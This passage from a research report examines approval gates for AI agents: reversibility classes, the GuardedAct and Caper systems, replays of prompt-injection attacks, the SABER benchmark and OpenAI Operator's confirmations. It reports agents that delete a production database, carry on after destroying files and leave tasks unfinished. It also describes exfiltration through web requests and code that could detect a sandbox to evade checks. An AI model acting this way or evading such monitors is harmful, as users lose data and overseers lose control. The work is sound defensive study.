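| R0, no effect | Nothing to undo | Listing the changes a programmer has staged, or marked for the next saved version | Act |
| R1, restorable | The actor can put back the exact earlier state | Saving a version of the code (a Git commit) | Act, then notify |
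| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of staged changes | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Changing rows in a database | Never act without authorisation |

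R3 also covers changes to access rights, credentials and the availability of a service. In the software that Waghmare and Sufi tested, the gate requires approval for R2, R3 and R4, while the application's existing permissions govern R0 and R1.

Each class assumes that the call works as requested and that an actor with particular access would have to undo it. The same deletion could be R1 for an administrator who can restore a backup and R3 for an agent that would have to ask the administrator.

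### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action qualifies as R1 only if it meets three conditions:

- A version history, or a copy made before the call, holds the complete earlier state.
- The actor can write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's deleted database failed the second condition because only Railway could restore it. An audit log can fail it too, if it records exactly which permissions an agent removed from a colleague but only an administrator can restore them.

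A sent message fails the third condition. Deleting it may remove the stored copy, but the recipient may already have read, forwarded or acted on it. The specification therefore puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the tool has a delete function. An operator can lower other classes by documenting a reason, but cannot lower the class of a disclosure. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, also separates restoring an agent's own state from recalling what the world has already seen. Rolling back the agent's conversation does not help either. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an agent's context is only half of the state, and its effects on the outside world may remain.

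Many changes notify someone as a side effect. For example, closing a support ticket may email everyone who follows it. The specification ignores these notifications and classifies the change by whether the actor can reopen the ticket. Without that exception, R4 would cover many routine updates. But a notification can contain confidential text, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

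### Restoration and compensation

R1 requires the exact earlier state, while R2 allows a limited difference that the actor's side accepts. Creating a table belongs in R2 because dropping it may not restore the database exactly. When Waghmare and Sufi created and dropped an SQLite table with automatic row numbering, a harmless, empty internal table stayed behind. A refund is a more familiar kind of compensation. The customer gets the money back but may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

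Database designers developed compensation for transactions whose steps they understood. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) shows how compensation can fail when an agent combines tools from different suppliers. In one example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight.

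Compensating can also be a mistake. If a payment request times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and an automatic refund could return money that nobody paid. Compensation also cannot undo what outsiders have already done in response to an action. If a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, the supplier's action stands. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation, and they see no remedy except controlling when outsiders can observe the offer.

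*POLAR* (2026), a gate that looks for ways to reverse a proposed action, turns these differences into scores. An exact inverse keeps its full score, a compensating step loses part of its score for what it cannot recover, and an external side effect scores zero.

Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

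### Arguments and unknown tools

A tool call's class can depend on its arguments. For example, a file-editing tool may offer a preview that leaves the file unchanged. The registry gives each tool a base class for its broadest effect and lists rules for narrower uses. The program checks the rules in order and applies the first match. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the call keeps the base class.

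A rule that lowers the class has to recognise a specific harmless form of the call, not just check that no dangerous word appears. For instance, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Similarly, during a later review of the registry, an AI assistant suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it had missed an option to write the results to a file.

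The program gave the expected class in all 738 checks that Waghmare and Sufi ran. They derived the expected classes from the rules the program uses, so the checks show that it follows those rules, but not that the rules are right.

A tool missing from the registry gets R4 unless it comes with a description the operator trusts. Too much caution leads only to an unnecessary review, as it does with an agent's own warnings, but an R0 default could let a tool that deletes customer records run unreviewed on its first day.

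### The protocol's own hints

MCP already lets a tool's developer attach four hints indicating whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. According to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the defaults are deliberately cautious, so a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. Applications must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted, because a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files.

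*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In a census of 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found that only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied. The hint has no meaning on a tool marked read-only. No hint describes how to compensate for an action.

Applications often ignore the hints too. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the user saw a prompt. They then paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications in the group. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application did not enforce human approval by default.

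Yao and colleagues also calculated that if every application followed the cautious default and asked about any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive, the share without approval would fall to 5.4%. But for harmless tools that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. A strict default would therefore add to approval fatigue. The 5.4% is also too low, because the filter missed most destructive tools. Including those would raise the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 applications and toolkits.

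Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes to compare them with their registry. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that reach outside systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and non-destructive ones became R1. No combination of hints produces R2.

| Class | Tools in the registry | Tools with comparable hints | Hints gave the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 (62.1%) | 303 | 280 |
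| R1 | 31 (5.8%) | 28 | 7 |
| R2 | 18 (3.4%) | 13 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 (7.3%) | 39 | 3 |
| R4 | 115 (21.5%) | 98 | 73 |

The registry and the hints differed on 118 of the 481 comparable tools, or 24.5%. Most of the agreement was on tools with no effect. The hints matched the registry's class for only 83 of the 178 tools that the registry places in R1 or above.

For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the gate requires approval. Using the hints, the gate would let 20 tools run that it would stop using the registry, including 10 that the registry rates irreversible and the hints mark as read-only. It would also stop 41 tools that it would let run using the registry. Nobody has independently checked the registry's classes, so these figures do not show which source is right. They also do not measure how often agents use each tool.

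### A review that was usually stricter

Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and were more lenient for 6.

The 51% match rate understates the registry's overall consistency because the sample included every tool in R1 and R2, the classes that are hardest to judge. Weighting the results by each class's share of the registry gives a match rate of about 74%.

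The review and the registry disagreed most on R1. They agreed on 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but on only 1 of 31 in R1. The review put the other 30 in a stricter class. Because the gate requires approval from R2 upwards, using the review's classes would make it stop almost every tool that the registry exempts as restorable.

Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could reverse it. The review is not enough to establish which assumptions are better, because it was not independent. Sufi co-authored the study and approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Some of the suggestions were also wrong, including the one for the page-search tool. A stronger test would have several people rate the tools separately, using the same evidence and definition of an outside effect.

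### Replaying recorded attacks

Waghmare and Sufi next applied the gate to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Some came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in content that the agent reads. The rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. In all, 1,209 runs were ordinary and 949 contained an attack.

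Attackers achieved their goal in 47 runs. In 29 of those, the researchers could identify the action responsible and checked whether the gate would have paused it.

The gate's rating of a call also depends on what the agent did earlier in the session. Once the agent has read any data, the gate raises the rating to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved the destination. According to the MCP blog, a tool that searches email is much more dangerous when the agent can also read untrusted content and communicate with outsiders, because an attacker can then plant an instruction to find private data and send it out.

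Fetching a web page can send data out, even though it looks like reading. An agent that has read a private message can leak it by requesting a web address that contains the text, and whoever runs the site can then read it in the server's logs.

| Rule | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions paused, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Ask about anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
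| Session-aware gate, web retrieval counted as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |
| Session-aware gate, web retrieval counted as possible disclosure | 1,904 | 29 |

The gate paused 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, but only because of how it treated web retrieval. When Waghmare and Sufi counted web retrieval as ordinary reading, the gate and the simple rule paused the same number. A read/write rule that also paused web requests might therefore have caught many of those 11 without a five-class registry, although they did not test one.

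All 11 came from AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, as did the extra prompts. Across 21 ordinary Slack runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47, or 38%. The overall increase was 0.5% because the customer-service runs produced more than 95% of the prompts, and both rules produced the same number there. An operator whose agents browse the web would probably see a rise closer to the Slack figure. The replay had no approved destinations, so the operator could reduce the rise by approving trusted ones in advance.

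The gate did not reduce prompts, even though it is meant to let agents make changes they can undo. This may be because it exempts few tools. The registry puts 203 tools in R1 or above, and a read/write rule would trigger prompts for roughly all of them. The class-based gate exempts only the 31 in R1. The replay used a different set of tools, but there was probably little room to reduce prompts there too.

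Automatic backups made little difference. The researchers simulated saving a copy of a file before the agent added to it, which would move the action to R1. Only 15 of 59 file additions qualified, and 14 of those were in runs with an attack, so the backups removed only one prompt from the ordinary runs.

The perfect score on attack actions is also based on few cases. Even if the 29 runs were independent, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of about 10%. Because the runs were recordings, no person saw a prompt or had to decide whether to refuse the action.

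### Undoing one change can erase another

In their recovery experiments, Waghmare and Sufi tested whether someone could reverse an agent's change after another person had continued working. They tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The results were the same for all four versions of the file.

| Method | Nobody else edited the file | Someone later edited another paragraph | Someone later edited the same line |
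|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the saved copy | Works | Erases the later edit | Erases the later edit |
| Restore only if the file is unchanged since the agent's edit | Works | Stops and keeps the later edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |
| Merge the earlier text with the later edit | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Stops and keeps the later edit |

Undoing the latest Git commit normally reverses the agent's work. But after a colleague added another commit, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, but the project's current history no longer included it.

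In the database case, an agent created a table, another user added a row, and the researchers dropped the table to undo the agent's change. This also deleted the user's row. The loss would be easier to miss because the database then matched its original state, and a test that checked only for that state would have counted the recovery as a success.

Earlier work in reinforcement learning also treated reversibility formally. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed that penalising an agent for moving away from the starting state can teach it to interfere with others, for example by taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. The paper's alternative, relative reachability, penalises an action by how much harder it makes other states to reach, on average, than if the agent had done nothing at that step, so breaking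 a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one.

These results mean that a change can become harder to undo after the gate has made its decision. An agent's commit may be safe to reverse at nine o'clock but not at ten, once a colleague has built on it. Notifying the user after an R1 action therefore works only if the user responds before others start to depend on the change.

Preparation can make even an R4 action recoverable. The registry puts changes to database rows in R4 because SQLite saves them immediately, so a later rollback command has nothing to cancel. The researchers recorded the old value before the agent's update, then reversed the update only if the row still held the agent's value. This restored the old value unless someone else had since changed the row, in which case it kept the newer value. They made the later changes one at a time, so they did not test simultaneous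 writes.

Some R1 actions are not always restorable. When a programmer was partway through merging two versions of a project, undoing the agent's commit brought back the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. R1 is therefore too lenient a class for commits made during a merge, at least with the undo method the registry describes.

Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends even more on circumstances. In the versions tested, reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers recovered an unsaved draft from a rich-text editor, while a page that saved every keystroke locally lost nothing. The registry puts closing a tab in R3, but no single class fits all of these cases. A gate would have to check which browser and page the agent was using, or measure the effect at run time.

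## Checking an action's effects before they become permanent

A gate that measures an action's effects, instead of looking up the action's class, must do so while someone can still cancel the action. Two systems published in autumn 2026 attempt this. GuardedAct simulates a proposed repair to an online service and estimates how much of the service the repair would disturb. Caper runs a command in an isolated environment, records what changed, and keeps or discards the result.

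### Simulating a repair to a live service

When part of a large online service fails, a badly chosen repair can take down parts that were still working. In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) built GuardedAct to check repairs that a language model proposes. The model reads a diagnosis of the fault and ranks candidate actions, which may be restarting a service, draining it (letting it finish its current requests without taking new ones), shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting the rate of requests, or restoring an earlier configuration.

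GuardedAct tries each candidate on a digital twin, a set of lightweight stand-ins connected in the same way as the real services. The twin replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius of an action is

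B = Σ w(s) × p(s)

where w(s) is the traffic of service s, scaled to between 0 and 1, and p(s) is the share of the simulated minute that it spends degraded. The sum covers services up to three connections away from the one under repair.

Each kind of action also has a reversibility score, r, between 0 and 1, which Cai and colleagues set using 30 hand-labelled records of past recoveries. GuardedAct combines the two figures into a score called rollback confidence:

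RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidates in the current incident. By default, an action runs automatically if it scores at least 0.6 and otherwise goes to a person. Despite its name, RC is not the probability that a rollback would work.

### What the formula lets through

An irreversible action can run without review if its blast radius is small enough. A restart has the lowest reversibility score, 0.1, but if its blast radius is 40% of the largest, it scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and runs without review. With the same blast radius, an action that nobody could reverse (r = 0) would score exactly 0.60 and also pass.

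| Action | Reversibility (r) | Largest share of Bmax at which it still runs automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% |
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 100% |

A configuration rollback can never score below 0.9, so the default gate would let one through even if the simulation showed every service failing.

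Whether an action passes also depends on the alternatives. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2. If the model also proposes a repair with a blast radius of 5, the restart scores 0.64 and runs. If the repair has a blast radius of 3, the restart scores 0.40 and goes to a person. If the restart is the only candidate, it scores 0.10, however small its blast radius. One proposal with a large blast radius therefore makes all the others look safer. GuardedAct also labels each action's risk as low, medium or high using cut-offs from 50 past incidents, which do not depend on the alternatives, but the decision formula does not use these labels.

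The blast radius also leaves out some kinds of harm, because it counts only slow responses and errors. A restart that lost half-finished payments without slowing responses or causing errors would have a blast radius of zero and a perfect score. A service with little traffic barely affects the blast radius, even if it runs the payroll.

A gate can avoid the offsetting problem by giving each property its own limit. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache. Both may have a 70% chance of fixing a fault, but the paper gives the restart a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. The paper's system rules out any action that exceeds its limit for blast radius, irreversibility or uncertainty.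 It measures uncertainty by how much five outcome predictors disagree.

In one test, a network fault hit a payment service. A standard runbook would have restarted the service, which risked corrupting payments in progress. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the connections instead, and the incident was over in 52 seconds.

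With the same figures, GuardedAct's formula would also have stopped the restart. The restart had the larger blast radius of the two candidates (0.52) and would have scored 0.41. But if the model had proposed a third repair with a blast radius of 0.8, the restart would have scored 0.62 and run. The separate limit would have blocked the restart in both cases.

When Dai and colleagues merged the three measures into one score, the rate of failed or harmful repairs rose from 11.2% to 15.2%. The merged version also sent fewer decisions to a person (15.2% against 36.5%), which may explain part of the difference. In a fairer comparison, where every method sent about 34% of decisions to a person, the full system had a rate of 11.4%, while two methods with a single safety budget had rates of 13.8% and 14.5%. Separate limits probably help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because those two methods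 also differed from the full system in other ways.

Some systems do not use a score to decide whether actions that affect outsiders need review. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), which is also about repairing online services, treats payments and messages to users as irreversible and requires emergency approval for them.

### How GuardedAct performed

Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network and ran 100 trials of each. They measured collateral damage, the share of previously healthy services that were degraded after the repair.

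| Method | Recovered within five minutes | Collateral damage | Average recovery time | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 s | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 s | 0% |
| Model limited to five kinds of action | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 s | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 s | 35% |

GuardedAct cut collateral damage by 20.4 percentage points compared with letting the model act directly. Limiting the model to five kinds of action accounted for 11.4 of those points, before any simulation. The other nine came from the simulation and the gate together, with a person reviewing about a third of the actions. None of the other methods had a reviewer, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the simulation. Cai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, but they reported the effect on recovery,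 not on collateral damage.

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%. It also raised the share of actions sent to a person from 5% to 80%, and recovery fell from 94% to 65%.

The simulation depends on an accurate map of how the services connect and on a correct diagnosis. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong service, GuardedAct can still run a repair that looks harmless in the simulation. The test also used a single benchmark, which is typical of the field. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 language-model systems for running online services. Only two had the authority to make changes, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison in production.

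### Running the command before deciding

GuardedAct can simulate its actions because there are only five kinds. A coding agent can type any shell command, and its effects may not be clear from the text. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. A project file called the Makefile determines what `make clean` deletes. It could delete only the build folder, which the next step recreates, or it could delete the source code and the project's history. A reviewer who sees only the command has to give the same answer in both cases.

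People who approve commands have the same problem. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. They point out that a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 40% of the reports that described recovery, the user could not fully recover the data or secrets involved.

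Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper to base the decision on what a command does. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and, in this case, no network access. For each command, Caper takes these steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or a connection. The agent does not see the output yet.
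3. It condenses the recording into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and any credentials the command read. For small text files, the report shows what changed in the text.
4. A separate model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command.

If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. The approver also gives a confidence level for its decision, but Caper acts only on the decision.

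In one test, a user asked for a database migration using `make migrate`. The command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it would lose data with no backup. The agent then read the project's files, backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

The checks add fairly little time and expense. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without a report. The isolated run added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Each task cost about $0.019, compared with $0.006 when the agent ran with no approver.

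### Results on two benchmarks

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that puts coding agents in realistic projects where a reasonable request can lead to harm. Some projects contain malicious instructions, some offer a risky shortcut, and others contain a warning that makes the requested action unsafe. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the resulting changes, and a model can flag violations that the rules miss. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and even the best, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of the runs it was able to carry out. Harm was most common in the projects with warnings, where the rate averaged 82.5%.

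Wu and colleagues used only the 682 SABER tasks that need just a shell, and they corrected rules that had flagged harmless commands, so their harm rates are not comparable with the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, had a harm rate of 79.6% in the original study and 52.7% in theirs.

They also built YoloFS-Ext, in which a user asks the agent to run a project's own tool, such as a code formatter. In 102 dangerous tasks, the tool does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the user never mentioned. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request, command and files, but the tool does only its job. Blocking a twin is always a mistake, so the share of twins blocked is the false-block rate.

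All the systems in the table used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. CARE applies rules to the command's text and asks a model about unclear cases. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge the text of requests and actions. YoloFS shows the agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions.

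| System | SABER: harm | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm | Hidden harm: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
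| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

On SABER, Caper's harm rate was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six existing systems. The correction to the rules does not explain the gap, because Caper's rate was also lower under the original rules, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the others. On the tasks with hidden harm, Caper's rate was 7.8%, and it blocked only one of the 102 harmless twins.

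The fairest comparison is inside Claude Code, where the researchers replaced auto mode's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the agent and the judging model the same. On SABER, the harm rate was 14.8% with the built-in classifier and 10.0% with Caper. On the hidden-harm tasks, it was 62.7% with the classifier and 6.9% with Caper. To keep the judging model the same, they ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the classifier's scores may not reflect the product as Anthropic ships it.

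Preventing harm usually did not get the task done. On SABER, Caper cut harm by 13 percentage points compared with no approval, but the share of tasks that the agent either completed safely or rightly declined rose by only about one point. The share in which the agent did no harm but left the task unfinished without good reason rose from about 14% to 26%.

The low false-block rate may not carry over to ordinary work either. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. SABER has no harmless twins, so the number of mistaken blocks is unknown. YoloFS-Ext consists of variations on 13 very small projects, and its hidden harm is always a destroyed file. The approver did even better on YoloFS-Ext when it was given the command and the effects report but not the user's request, with 1.0% harm and no twins blocked. A fixed rule against destroying existing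 files might therefore do well on these tasks too, although the researchers did not test one. Distinguishing deletions the user wanted from those the user did not want is harder and requires knowing the request.

### Predicted and observed effects

Running every command in isolation takes some engineering, so a designer might prefer to have a model read the code and predict what it will do. Wu and colleagues tested this on the hidden-harm tasks. The predicting model could read the command and follow references to other files up to three levels deep, but it could not read compiled programs. The approver then received the prediction instead of the effects report.

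| What the approver saw | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm in only four more of the 102 tasks than observations did, and they led to 62 more false blocks. With predictions, the approver blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program and 46% of those whose tool was a short, readable script. Wu and colleagues attribute the false blocks to the uncertainty a prediction leaves.

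False alarms matter more in everyday use, where most commands are harmless, than in the benchmark, where half the tasks are dangerous. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 commands hide something harmful. At the benchmark's false-alarm rates, the approver with predictions would block about 6,100 of the 9,900 harmless commands, while the approver with observations would block about 100. A person who had to review 6,100 false alarms would soon stop reading them.

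*False Prophets* (2026), a study of attacks on models that simulate a computer, warns that wrong predictions can also lead a gate to allow harmful actions. It describes a simulation that assumes the machine has a setting that contains the workspace's location, as an automated build server would. If the setting is empty on the real machine, a command meant to delete everything in the workspace may delete files elsewhere.

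Predictions have had mixed results in other settings. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores. When a prediction of harm could block an action, all four models followed the safety rules better on the computer tasks, by 3 to 10 points. But the share of household tasks confirmed as safely completed rose for one model and fell for the other three. The predictions also made the models process about six times as much text on the computer tasks.

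Predictions were less reliable the further ahead they extended. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the benefit came from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

GuardedAct's simulation is also a prediction, though it comes from replayed measurements instead of a language model. Cai and colleagues did not report how often the twin's forecast matched the repair's effect on the test system, or how many harmless repairs the gate sent to a person. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether GuardedAct has the same weakness as the predictions in Wu and colleagues' test.

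### Leaving the agent to undo the damage

YoloFS gives the agent much the same information about file changes as Caper gives its approver, but only after the command has run. It then relies on the agent to notice the harm. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The main problem was that the agent often accepted the damage as part of the job.

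Zhong and colleagues, who designed YoloFS, saw the same thing in their tests. In one, a script copied a project's source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but treated it as normal for a deployment. An agent that chooses to run a command has already decided that it suits the task, whereas Caper's approver did not choose the command and makes its decision before the agent sees the result.

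Undoing actions with YoloFS also erased more of the agent's work. The agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks with YoloFS, compared with 60.8% with Caper. Caper reverses only the blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked, which helps the agent find another route.

On SABER, YoloFS did no better than having no approval, with a harm rate of 21.2% compared with 19.7%. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to credentials that nobody can take back once the agent has sent them. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and the two sets of runs used different agent software.

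The comparison also puts YoloFS at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues left out its user checks. The original system asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, and it keeps every change provisional until the user approves it at the end. Wu and colleagues instead judged the files as the agent would have handed them over. The 35.3% is therefore the share of tasks in which the damage would have reached the user's final review, where the user could still have rejected it. In Zhong and colleagues' own test, the agent corrected 8 of 11 harmful results and left the other 3 for the user to reject. Whether users would have rejected them depends on how carefully they read the list of changes.

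### A model still judges what is acceptable

An effects report can show that a file is gone, but a model still has to decide whether the user would mind. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker approver, reporting the observed effects to it cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it. The report led this approver to allow more commands, including some it should have stopped.

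The content of the report also matters. When the researchers removed the excerpts showing how text had changed, harm from overwritten files rose from 3 tasks to 10, because the approver could see only that a file had changed size. Harm from deleted files hardly changed.

The report also describes only one run. Caper keeps the result of the run it observed, so the command cannot behave differently between the check and the approval. But a script that was harmless in that run can act differently when the agent runs it again later or when a colleague runs it on another machine. An attacker could write code that detects the isolated environment and waits, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes such an attacker.

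Caper also checks only shell commands, so if an agent overwrites a configuration file with its editing tool, the decision is based on the proposed edit alone.

### Effects outside the container

Restoring a snapshot brings back only the files in the container. If a command sends a message or changes a record on someone else's server, the effect remains, so Wu and colleagues turned off the network and reported attempted connections instead. This prevents the harm, but it leaves the gate without information about what the outside system would have done. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it by sending a request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Caper would have reported an attempt to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete a live database and its backups.

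The researchers suggest sending such requests to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and returns a placeholder answer. The approver could then read the request itself. In PocketOS's case, though, a placeholder would not have shown what the string of letters and numbers in the request referred to. Some providers offer test versions of their services, but these show only the effect on test data.

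Systems that group an agent's actions into transactions have the same limit. *Cordon* (2026) can roll back local changes, but it has to delay, audit or compensate for messages and requests to outside services. *Atomix* (2026) treats a trip's confirmation email as irreversible. For an email or a payment, a gate usually has to hold the action and evaluate it from the recipient, the content and the amount, because the action can't be safely carried out first and checked afterward.

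## OpenAI's rules for purchases, messages and other outside effects

OpenAI trained Operator, its first browser agent, to ask before paying because an agent that has paid the wrong shop can't take the money back by itself. Released in January 2025, Operator controlled a web browser by reading screenshots and moving a cursor, and could order groceries or book a table. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm. The agent's confidence had no role in that policy, so Operator was supposed to ask before buying a pair of shoes even if it was certain they were the right ones.

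The system card and OpenAI's *Introducing Operator research preview* describe four kinds of control:

- Operator asked for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.
- It handed the browser to the user to enter passwords and payment details.
- On sensitive sites, such as email and financial services, the user had to watch. Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page.
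- It refused banking transactions, share trading and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application.

OpenAI also ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes, and a user could easily have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, two cases of removing labels from many emails at once, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food delivery.

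Only the email and the food order reached an outside party. A gate that covered only external commitments would have missed the other three actions, including the medication reminder, which could have been the most dangerous of the five. OpenAI's rule also covered changes to the user's own accounts.

### How often the agents asked

OpenAI tested Operator, with its safeguards in place, on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. On average, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

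OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but that is plausible only if users catch nearly every mistake when the agent asks. For example, if five tasks in every 100 would end in a serious mistake and the agent asks in 92% of those cases, 0.4 serious mistakes per 100 tasks remain when the user always notices the problem. If the user notices half the time, 2.7 remain, a reduction of only 46%. The 92% figure also doesn't account for unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would have scored 100%.

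OpenAI later moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3, a newer model, with extra training on when to ask and when to refuse. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with research tools and a command line. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT agent with both versions of Operator.

| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
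| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch and leak private data | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The rate of asking for confirmation barely changed. The card does not give the number of cases, but on a test of about 600 tasks, differences this small would be within the margin of error. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as failures.

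ChatGPT agent did better on the most consequential actions. It asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. These rates are encouraging, but how much they show depends on the number of cases, which is unpublished. In a manual check for accidental sharing of sensitive data, the agent passed all eight tests, but that result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%.

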